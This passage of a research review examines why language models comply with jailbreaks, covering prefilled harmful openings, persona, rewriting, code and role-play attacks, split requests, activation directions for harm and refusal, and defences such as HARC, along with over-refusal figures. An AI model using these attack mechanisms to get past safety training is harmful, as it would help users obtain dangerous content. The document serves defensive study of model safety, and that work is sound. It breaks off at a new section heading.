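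Lyu and colleagues found the more basic problem that a model can begin with a refusal and still give a harmful answer. When they placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time. The models followed the most recent text rather than the first few words, as autoregressive consistency would suggest.

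They then trained Llama to return to its refusal after such passages and compared this with two other kinds of training. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer.

| Training | 25-token passage inside a refusal | 100-token passage inside a refusal | 100-token passage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 20.9% |
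| Recovery from passages inside a refusal | 2.7% | 5.9% | 21.2% |

Training models to recover from a bad start only partly helped them recover from bad passages inside a refusal. The comparison may be a little unfair to Qi and colleagues' method, because Lyu and colleagues always used bad starts of 50 tokens instead of varying the length. Lyu and colleagues' own training also reduced the success rate of attacks using computer-optimised text from 34.5% to 2.5% on a third set of requests. These attacks may therefore depend more on the model's tendency to continue what it has begun than one would infer from Qi and colleagues' results.

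### Putting a decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use shallow alignment in *ShallowDefend* instead of trying to remove it. If the first words of an answer steer the rest, a developer can put an explicit safety decision there. Their model first writes one line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply.

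The researchers train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. The training conversations come from requests already labelled harmful or harmless. The model earns a reward if its decision matches the label and a reply follows, so a simple rule can score it. In a second version, another model judges the replies, and the model being trained has a third option, which is to steer the user towards something safe.

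Ma and colleagues tested two small models on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The table shows the version with the simple rule. "Format only" means the model was told to write the assessment and decision but was not trained to do so. XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal, so lower scores are better on those two.

| Model and measure | Original | Format only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
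| Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers, average of five tests | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers to human-written attacks | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B: safe answers, average of five tests | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-8B: safe answers to human-written attacks | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
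| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal, XSB | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |

The gains in safety are large, but so is the loss of helpfulness. Ma and colleagues call that loss modest, yet both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. Some of the safety gain probably comes from refusing more prompts of every kind. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

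Ma and colleagues trained versions of Llama without the assessment line or without the decision line to find out which mattered more. Removing the decision weakened safety much more than removing the assessment. Against human-written attacks, the version without the decision was less safe than the original model, even though it still wrote an assessment.

They also overwrote the decision in 104 conversations. Every reply was safe when they forced the format-only models to begin with a decision to refuse, but safety fell sharply when they forced a decision to comply. Qi and colleagues found the same effect with refusal phrases, which shows that an early commitment can control what follows. But even after a forced decision to comply, the trained models remained far safer than the format-only ones, so training had also changed the replies.

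Ma and colleagues' KL measurement is harder to interpret. The divergence between the trained and format-only models was spread over the positions where the assessment would normally come, peaked near where the decision would be, and then faded. They conclude that training moved the safety-relevant changes into the assessment and decision. However, they took the measurement on ordinary answers from the original model, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision, so the forced decisions are better evidence.

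The protection is still fairly shallow. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then added the start of a harmful reply, a few tokens removed most of the format-only models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, while the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its format-only version. The design isn't meant to stop someone who can write part of the model's answer, and Ma and colleagues tested it only against scripted attackers who did not adapt to the model's replies.

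### What the first words leave unexplained

Shallow alignment explains why a model keeps going after a bad start, but not why it makes one. That is enough when an attacker writes the opening, but many jailbreaks change only the request. Karne's softened requests supplied none of the answer, and the model began to help on its own, so something must have gone wrong before it wrote the first word.

This explanation is especially incomplete for structured reasoning attacks. The early steps of such a task may be harmless, so a helpful opening can be appropriate even if harm appears later. In the example of the shop, the assistant had no reason to open with a refusal, because the customer had asked a riddle. Shallow alignment could help explain why a model doesn't stop when it reaches the harmful part, but we can't tell from it whether the model recognised the harm and carried on or never recognised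 it.

Reasoning models raise a different problem because the first words they write belong to the reasoning trace rather than the answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measured KL divergence from the base model along these traces. In two models with earlier kinds of safety training, STAR-1 and SafeChain, the divergence was either low throughout or fell as the trace grew longer. The paper's own training method kept it higher. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar result for another method, with high divergence throughout the output on safety prompts and low divergence on general ones.

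These curves suggest that safety training can affect more than the opening of a response, but they measure only how much a model changed. A model that learned to write every sentence more cautiously would also show high divergence throughout, even if it still gave harmful answers.

The trace itself may also weaken refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less safe only when the researchers let them write a trace. An explanation based on the first few words of the answer would not predict this. But early commitment may still matter in these models, since in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict, before a model wrote any visible reasoning, whether it would refuse.

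## Recognising harm and refusing it are separate inside the model

The third step of the argument relies on the assumption that a model recognises the harm even when it completes a harmful task. Behaviour alone can't show whether this is true, and FAR.AI's labelling check covered only the plain requests. Researchers therefore look at the activations that a model computes between reading a request and writing an answer.

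### Finding a direction

The main tool is the direction introduced earlier. If h(x) is the list of numbers that a model computes for prompt x, at a chosen layer and token, the calculation is:

d = (average of h(x) over harmful prompts) − (average of h(x) over harmless prompts)

v = d ÷ (length of d)

Suppose each prompt produces only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1), so d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (2, 3) is scored by multiplying each number by its counterpart in v and adding the results, which gives 3.6. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new prompt's score is slightly closer to the harmless average.

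Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

As with a probe, the model may not use what a direction measures. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it, and check whether the answer changes.

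### From one direction to two

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

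The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the direction, which is the difference between the two averages, could represent harm, refusal or both.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, separates recognising harm from refusing it by using cases where models accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The researchers compared the models' activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The activations thus seemed to reflect harm at the first position and the coming decision at the second. In Llama 2, the directions from these two positions had a cosine similarity of only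 about 0.1.

The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction tended to change the model's judgement from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

A reader of the authors' summary objected that "No" is a refusal word here, so the refusal direction may only make such words more likely without making the model decline. The authors largely agreed and called the effect shallow. If they are right, the refusal direction may correspond, inside the model, to the refusal openings that Qi and colleagues studied.

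When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal harm signal barely changed, which is further evidence that recognising harm and refusing it are separate. The harm and refusal signals are still connected, since adding the harm direction to a harmless request also made models refuse it.

Refusals unrelated to harm also suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals to answer questions about things that don't exist or that the model can't know. It used 213 sets of four matched prompts, so that each refused prompt had a close counterpart that the models answered. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they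 were most similar. Because a similar direction appears when a model declines a harmless question about a fictional person, much of the refusal direction must represent something more general than harm.

Refusal itself involves more than one direction inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

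Anthropic's researchers interpret the earlier work differently. In a 2025 paper on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and suggested that the directions found in past studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal. They add that Haiku may differ from the models in those studies because its safety training may be stronger. An informal follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), describes Haiku refusing a harmless safety question because one word was spelled unusually. In its refusal, Haiku described a harmful request that the user had not made. A model can therefore refuse without understanding the request.

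*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a further separation, found by removing weights instead of editing activations. Without the weights most involved in producing harmful content, a model was much less able to write it but could still detect harm and explain it. Recognising harm, refusing and writing harmful text therefore seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

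### How three kinds of attack differ

If harm and refusal have separate signals, an attack could suppress either one or both. Chua and colleagues tested this in HARC on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their attacks gave the model a persona, rewrote the request in more respectable terms, or disguised it as code. They measured both signals at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The table shows the results for successful attacks on Llama.

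| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | High | High |
| Code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

After the model has read the request but before it begins to answer, only the persona attack clearly matches the argument's third step. The rewriting attack lowered the harm signal below its level for ordinary harmless prompts, perhaps because the rewritten requests resembled educational questions.

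Successful attacks that rewrite the prompt still show a high refusal signal. If the direction controls refusal, the model should have refused these prompts. Either the signal was too weak to cause a refusal, or the direction captures only part of what makes a model refuse.

The pattern is also less clear in Qwen. Persona and rewriting attacks left both signals at moderate to high levels, and only the code attack had much the same effect as in Llama.

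The rise of the harm signal during the answer is probably the most important result for the argument, because it suggests that a model can fail to detect harm in a request and still detect it in its own output. Chua and colleagues argue that by then the model is too far into the answer to stop, which fits the earlier evidence that models tend to continue what they have begun.

Chua and colleagues built the answer-side harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high score means that the activations resemble those of a model writing harmful text. A model writing harmful text would be expected to score high even if it had not reconsidered the request and noticed a problem. It is also harder to tell whether the answer-side harm direction or the refusal direction is active in Qwen, where the two had a cosine of 0.69 at a late layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

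### Training the two signals together

If a model often registers harm without refusing, one remedy is to train it so that both signals appear together. HARC does this with a coupling loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refusal), so both cosines should stay at or below zero.

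If the target is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the whole penalty of 0.4 comes from refusal, because the harm signal already exceeds the target. Training therefore pushes the refusal signal up. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch harm that shows up only there. They also train the model on sample refusals and penalise changes to its answers on harmless prompts.

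The formula adds two separate penalties, with no term linking the two signals. But the two directions became more alike in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, so some coupling seems to have happened in practice.

The table compares the original models with versions trained only on sample refusals and versions trained with HARC. The first five rows give attack success rates, and the last gives over-refusal on XSTest.

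| Measure | Llama: original | Llama: refusals only | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusals only | Qwen: HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Fictional scenario | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Average of the four | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
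| Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced average attack success 4.67-fold on Llama and 4.75-fold on Qwen, but training on sample refusals alone achieved at least three quarters of that reduction, so the coupling should not be credited with the full reduction.

HARC's advantage is clearer on over-refusal, which rose sharply with ordinary refusal training and fell with HARC. Even here, the coupling may not be the only cause. HARC's penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts probably helped too, and the version trained only on refusals lacked that penalty.

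Training helped least against the code attack, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. This may be because the training prompts were ordinary harmful requests. What the model learned from them could carry over to disguised requests that it already represented similarly, but it represented the code requests differently. Chua and colleagues instead say that the loss has almost nothing to amplify when a prompt activates neither direction. That explanation is less likely because it doesn't follow from the formula, which gives the largest penalties to harmful prompts that activate both directions weakly.

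The method helped more on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where the code attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. But Chua and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, and they found that someone who can retrain the model can undo the defence.

### Harm that the model registers and does not act on

Some attacks leave the request unchanged and supply the opening of the answer. This is a cleaner test because nothing in the request hides the harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. It refused all of them when asked plainly but complied with 97 under the attack.

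A probe trained to detect harm gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered, 0.966 to those it refused, and 0.055 to harmless requests. Three other small models gave similar results, with average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 for the harmful requests they answered.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway, because the comparison could hardly have come out otherwise. The attack adds text only after the request, and a model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. As Kwon points out, the probe's reading of a request is therefore identical with and without the attack. The model refused so few requests under the attack that his "refused" group consists of requests made without it, and these are largely the same requests that it answered under the attack. The result does establish that the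 model had a strong harm signal available when it began to answer.

A weaker version of the attack is more informative because the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, which lets us compare the two groups. A randomly chosen refused request has a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Refusal seems to depend partly on how strong the harm signal is, and the full attack overwhelms it.

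Kwon then added the harm direction back while the model was writing its answer. In one setting, this restored refusal for 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for a random direction of the same size. Adding the direction only during the first half of the answer restored as much refusal as adding it throughout. Adding it only during the second half had almost no effect, even at double strength.

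The random direction is an important control because almost any disturbance can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. When Kwon replaced the model's whole internal state at the start of the answer, refusal returned every time, whether the replacement was the average state for harmful prompts or for harmless ones.

Another control suggests that the supplied opening works mainly because models continue the text they are given, not because it disables anything specific to safety. In a version of the model without safety training, Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the opening. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of other text instead.

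Models can also fail to refuse a prompt even when a harm signal is already clear partway through their layers. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts crossed the danger threshold by layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

### Where role-play weakens the signal

Role-play attacks add a persona and a scenario but still state the harmful request openly. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) uses them to find where the harm signal fades. The study tested four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the same requests in role-play.

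For each model, the researchers measured the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, first without role-play and then with it. Their score is the share of the original difference that survives:

score = (difference with role-play · difference without it) ÷ (difference without it · itself)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

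In the later layers of three models, the harm signal scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself for requests that the models refused without role-play but answered with it. At the tokens just before the answer, it scored only 0.09 to 0.14. For the few requests that the models still refused under role-play, it scored 0.26 to 0.30 at those tokens. Much less of the harm signal was present at the start of the answer than in the request, which Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation.

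The measurements show only that the signal is strong in one place and weak in the other, not that it travels between them, as the name suggests. The main comparison has another flaw. In three of the four models, the role-play prompts also lacked a short standard instruction that the plain prompts had. Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing instruction is probably not the whole explanation.

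The activations just before the answer affect whether the model refuses. When researchers restored the difference in these activations that role-play had removed, the best settings brought back refusal in every case, but the researchers tested those settings on the same requests they had used to find them.

A later experiment made the models more inclined to refuse, but no better at telling which requests to refuse. The researchers reversed the average internal change caused by adding the scenario, then tested this edit on new requests. It raised refusal of harmful requests, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. This is probably because the edit shifted the model's internal state by the same amount and in the same direction for every prompt, harmful or not.

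When Kwon added a harm direction to a small model's answers, the model refused 12% of harmless requests in one setting and none in another, so over-refusal is not inevitable. The side effects seem to depend on the model, the strength of the edit, and how closely the direction tracks harm.

### What refusal depends on in different models

These findings don't show how much of a model's understanding goes into a refusal. A model might refuse because of a narrow signal for harm or because of a broader moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this by finding directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. He then took closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and copied part of the activations from one request to the other. If refusal depends on that part, copying it should change the model's tendency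 to refuse.

He did this most thoroughly with OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs. Copying 16 moral directions transferred 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. Adding broader moral content therefore changed the model's judgements but had little further effect on its refusals.

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Type of evidence |
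|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | A narrow harm signal | Intervention |
| GPT-OSS-20B | A narrow harm signal | Correlation |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Intervention |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the narrow harm signal, but unclear how much | Intervention, on 19 pairs |

The pattern holds in two of the four models, and it differs slightly from the one in the argument's third step. OLMo's refusals respond to harm but mostly don't draw on the rest of the model's moral understanding. They track more than the surface of a request but less than everything the model understands about it, which puts them between the two options in the fourth step.

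In Llama, refusal and judgement are harder to separate. Copying the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson removed Llama's refusal direction, its accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The same kind of edit barely affected OLMo's judgement.

The percentages make the OLMo result look more certain than it is. The confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests in one test, so there were few refusals to explain. The four models also differ in size, training and design, any of which could explain why their results differ.

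### Whether the signal is really recognition

A probe can succeed without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes learn trigger words and the typical form of instructions, and that simple methods based on short word sequences do about as well. The researchers had suspected this because the probes did poorly on prompts unlike their training data.

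Kwon's probe has some of this weakness. Its scores averaged 0.97 on harmful requests from the collection it was trained on, but only 0.49 on harmful requests with different phrasing. Harmless prompts that sounded dangerous averaged 0.21, so the probe wasn't merely detecting frightening words. Still, the drop to 0.49 makes it an unreliable guide to whether a model recognises harm in a disguised request.

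The interventions are better evidence, because changing a pattern that the model doesn't use should have no effect. But their results don't always replicate. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test in which adding the harm direction changes a model's answer about whether a request is harmful. Adding the direction changed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared it with random directions of the same size.

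Most of the models are also small and open, because researchers need access to a model's activations. The detailed experiments mainly used models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, and even the few models tested at around 70 billion fall well short of today's strongest systems. Larger models may connect recognition to refusal more reliably, or they may recognise many more disguised requests as harmful without refusing more often. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a rare study of a commercial model's internals, but it covers only a handful of prompts.

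The Transformer Circuits Thread paper also reports that when an attack hid the subject of the request, Haiku did not form a representation of the harmful request until it had already begun to comply. The code attack in HARC is similar, with a harm signal close to that of harmless prompts. Among the attacks Chua and colleagues measured, it is also the most like a structured reasoning attack, because the model has to work through the code to reach the harmful content. The third step of the argument therefore has the least support for structured reasoning attacks, which are the argument's subject, and the most for attacks that state the request openly.

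## When the model does not see the harm at all

The argument's third step assumes that the model notices the harm, since a model can't disregard a harm it hasn't noticed. But under an attack like the code attack in HARC, the model may never work out what the request is for.

A model can fail to detect harm for two reasons. The first is a gap in coverage, where the request comes in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training never included. The second is composition, where separate pieces become a harmful request only when combined, and the model may combine them without checking the result for harm.

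### Forms of input that safety training missed

Researchers still use the two explanations that *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed for jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, applies when a prompt makes a model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflict with its safety training. The second, mismatched generalization, applies when an input falls outside the examples in safety training but within the much broader range of pre-training text. The model can then understand the input and act on it, but its refusal training does not take effect.

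Competing objectives are compatible with the argument's third step, because a model could recognise the harm and still give more weight to following instructions. Shallow alignment is similar, since the habit of continuing a text outweighs the habit of refusing once an answer has begun. With mismatched generalization, the model may not recognise the harm at all, so it may have no tendency to refuse.

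The clearest sign of mismatched generalization came from a test of 32 harmful requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and only 3% of its answers were harmful. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain text. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in role-play form, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on such prompts. But it also refused a harmless role-play request and remained vulnerable to other attacks, so it seems to have learned to refuse role-play prompts rather than to recognize harm.

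Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, since safety training often penalizes moving too far from the original model. Mismatched generalization may get worse, because a larger model can interpret more forms of input and safety training has to cover them all. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model. For example, an outer filter can't detect harm in a text it can't decode.

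These experiments used models from 2023 and looked only at their answers, so they can't show whether GPT-4 missed the harm or recognized it and answered anyway. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence of mismatched generalization, in which attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined. However, FAR.AI's attacks included encodings and translations, and none was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently cover many forms of input, at least with outer filters.

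### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

A model that misses the harm in an unfamiliar input may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. Then they tested it on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of attack absent from the training data.

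In the ordinary test, the model gave one answer, picking its most likely token at every step. In the other test, the researchers sampled several answers and counted the attack as a failure if at least one was safe. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column covers the training method the researchers propose as a replacement.

| Type of request | Refusal training: one answer | Refusal training: any of 8 safe | Refusal training: any of 64 safe | Proposed training: one answer |
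|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewording | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Because the rates fall so steeply with more samples, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that refusal training fails to get the model to use it consistently.

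The sampling test is too lenient to show that the model recognises the harm. More samples raise the chance of at least one safe answer, so a model that answers safely only 5% of the time would still pass 96% of the time with 64 samples (1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96). Some of the safe answers may also be garbled or off-topic. The test shows that the model can respond safely, but a rare safe response need not come from recognising the harm.

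The proposed training gives better evidence that the model didn't simply lack the knowledge to see through a disguise. It used the same collection of harmful requests and no examples of the attacks, yet it cut the average success rate of the four attacks from 61% to 16%. Better explanations of plain requests shouldn't have helped so much if the model had only been missing that knowledge.

The method has three parts:

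1. GPT-4o, a stronger model, receives each harmful request with written guidelines. They tell it to reason in several steps, review its progress and give each step a safety score from 0 to 1.
2. Other models check the responses and keep only those that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal.
3. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone, so that it should reason this way without the guidelines.

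In a smaller experiment, reasoning in steps alone cut the success rate of cipher attacks from 50.0% to 2.5%. It barely helped against role-play attacks, which succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding the reviews and scores reduced the role-play rate to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its final answer on the scores reduced it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, detecting harm was not always enough to prevent an answer. In one example, the model gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then answered anyway.

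It is less clear that the knowledge came from Llama. When a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning instead of GPT-4o, the trained model answered 18.0% of plain harmful requests and complied with 80.0% of persuasion attacks. If the training mostly drew out what Llama already knew, changing the model that wrote the reasoning should have mattered less, so some of the improvement probably came from GPT-4o.

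The researchers' plots of activations suggest that the refusal-trained model was not detecting the harm in the attacks. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but the attacks overlapped with the harmless requests. After the proposed training, almost all the attacks were separate too. These plots are only a rough guide because they reduce thousands of numbers to a simple picture.

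This training still leaves gaps, as the 44.0% for persuasion shows. On a related model, two older methods that train activations directly held persuasion attacks to 2% and 4%, compared with 26% for the new method. When Wang and colleagues added a further guideline about roles and scenarios to the prompt, an automated attack's success rate fell from 58% to 4% against their 70-billion-weight model, but only from 94% to 84% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

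However, they wrote that guideline after seeing how the attack worked, so someone still had to notice the gap first. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) tries to automate the writing of guidelines by having a model write its own for a newly observed attack and then learn to follow it unprompted.

### Harm that exists only in combination

Wider coverage doesn't help much if no single part of the input is harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the problem for a user who splits a harmful goal h into requests q1, q2, …, qk, which achieve h together but not individually. A safety check applied to one request at a time could work perfectly and still pass them all.

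All the pieces of a harmful request can also arrive in a single prompt. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each presented in four ways. In the baseline, the prompt stated the whole request. In the other versions, the model had to merge two pieces, follow a chain of three, or combine four by working out a link that none of them stated. The prompts had either no extra text or enough text from books to make them about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

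The table gives the average attack success rate across the models. The rate counts only answers with the highest harmfulness score, so it leaves out milder failures.

| What the model has to do | No extra text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the whole request | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Merge two pieces | 40% | 54% | 55% |
| Follow a chain of three | 46% | 57% | 59% |
| Infer a link among four | 48% | 60% | 60% |

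Simply splitting the request accounts for most of the increase. Without extra text, the split versions succeeded 44 percentage points more often than the baseline, and long prompts widened the difference to about 53 points. Extra reasoning steps added comparatively little.

The three models that Fu and colleagues checked correctly combined matched harmless pieces at least 95% of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the task. When the pieces added up to something harmful, the models could still combine them but often didn't refuse.

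This test does not measure composition alone, though. In 161 of the 300 sets of pieces, at least one piece contained a hint of harm, so the models often had some warning before they combined anything. The pieces also supplied much of the harmful detail, so some of the successful answers may have given an attacker little new information.

### Whether better or longer reasoning helps

Fu and colleagues found no tendency for better reasoners to be safer. We would expect one if models missed composed harm because they reason poorly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models on a public mathematics ranking, but split requests succeeded against it 85% of the time in the longest prompts. The rate was 22% for GPT-5.2, which had a lower mathematics score, and 66% for GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5 (29%) was safer than the more capable Sonnet 4.5 (48%).

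Companies train their models for safety in different ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability. They do show that strong reasoning is not enough, at least in these older models.

Letting the same model think for longer helped. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high in GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, cut the attack success rate from 28% to 8% in prompts without extra text and from 88% to 37% in the longest prompts. The researchers also read the reasoning traces of the smaller GPT-oss-20b to see how it failed. The next table covers split requests in prompts of 16,000 tokens.

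| Thinking effort | Safe answer | Harm not identified | Warned, then answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, nearly four-fifths of the harmful answers followed traces in which the model never identified the harm. More thinking removed most of these failures, but only about half of those in which the model gave a warning and then helped. The model therefore seems to miss the harm in some requests and to recognize it but help anyway in others, and missing it was more common here. Relying on traces may overstate how often the model missed the harm, because a model can represent harm in its activations without writing about it.

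Safety training for reasoning models has also had mixed results. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both versions blocked every request that appeared whole, but split requests still succeeded 18% and 45% of the time, down from 66% for the original. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, so some of the gain probably came from refusing more requests of every kind.

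### Four outcomes and their repairs

When a model receives a harmful request, it either recognises the harm or doesn't, and it either refuses or answers. Of the four combinations, all need repair except recognising the harm and refusing.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the harm** | This is the intended result. | Recognition does not lead to refusal. Train the model to act on what it recognises, even partway through an answer. |
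| **Does not recognise the harm** | Refusal depends on surface features. Teach the reasons for refusing, and include harmless requests that look similar. | The model is blind to the harm. Train on more forms of input, or have the model judge what the pieces add up to. |

A model that refuses requests without recognizing the harm in them can pass a test of direct requests, but it fails when the wording changes. It also refuses harmless requests, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play. A developer who only counts refusals can't distinguish this model from one that recognizes the harm.

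The failures in the two cells on the right look alike from outside, but fixing one may do little for the other. Training a model to act on its harm signal won't help if the signal is missing. HARC's weak results against the code attack are consistent with this. A model that already warns about a request before answering it doesn't need more examples of harm.

A model can also recognise harm late. Under HARC's rewriting attack, Llama seemed to move from the bottom row to the top while it was writing. With composed requests, the model may be unable to recognise the full harm until it has put the parts together. To avoid completing a harmful answer, it then has to combine them before it starts to answer, or be able to stop partway through.

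### When a harmless answer completes a harmful plan

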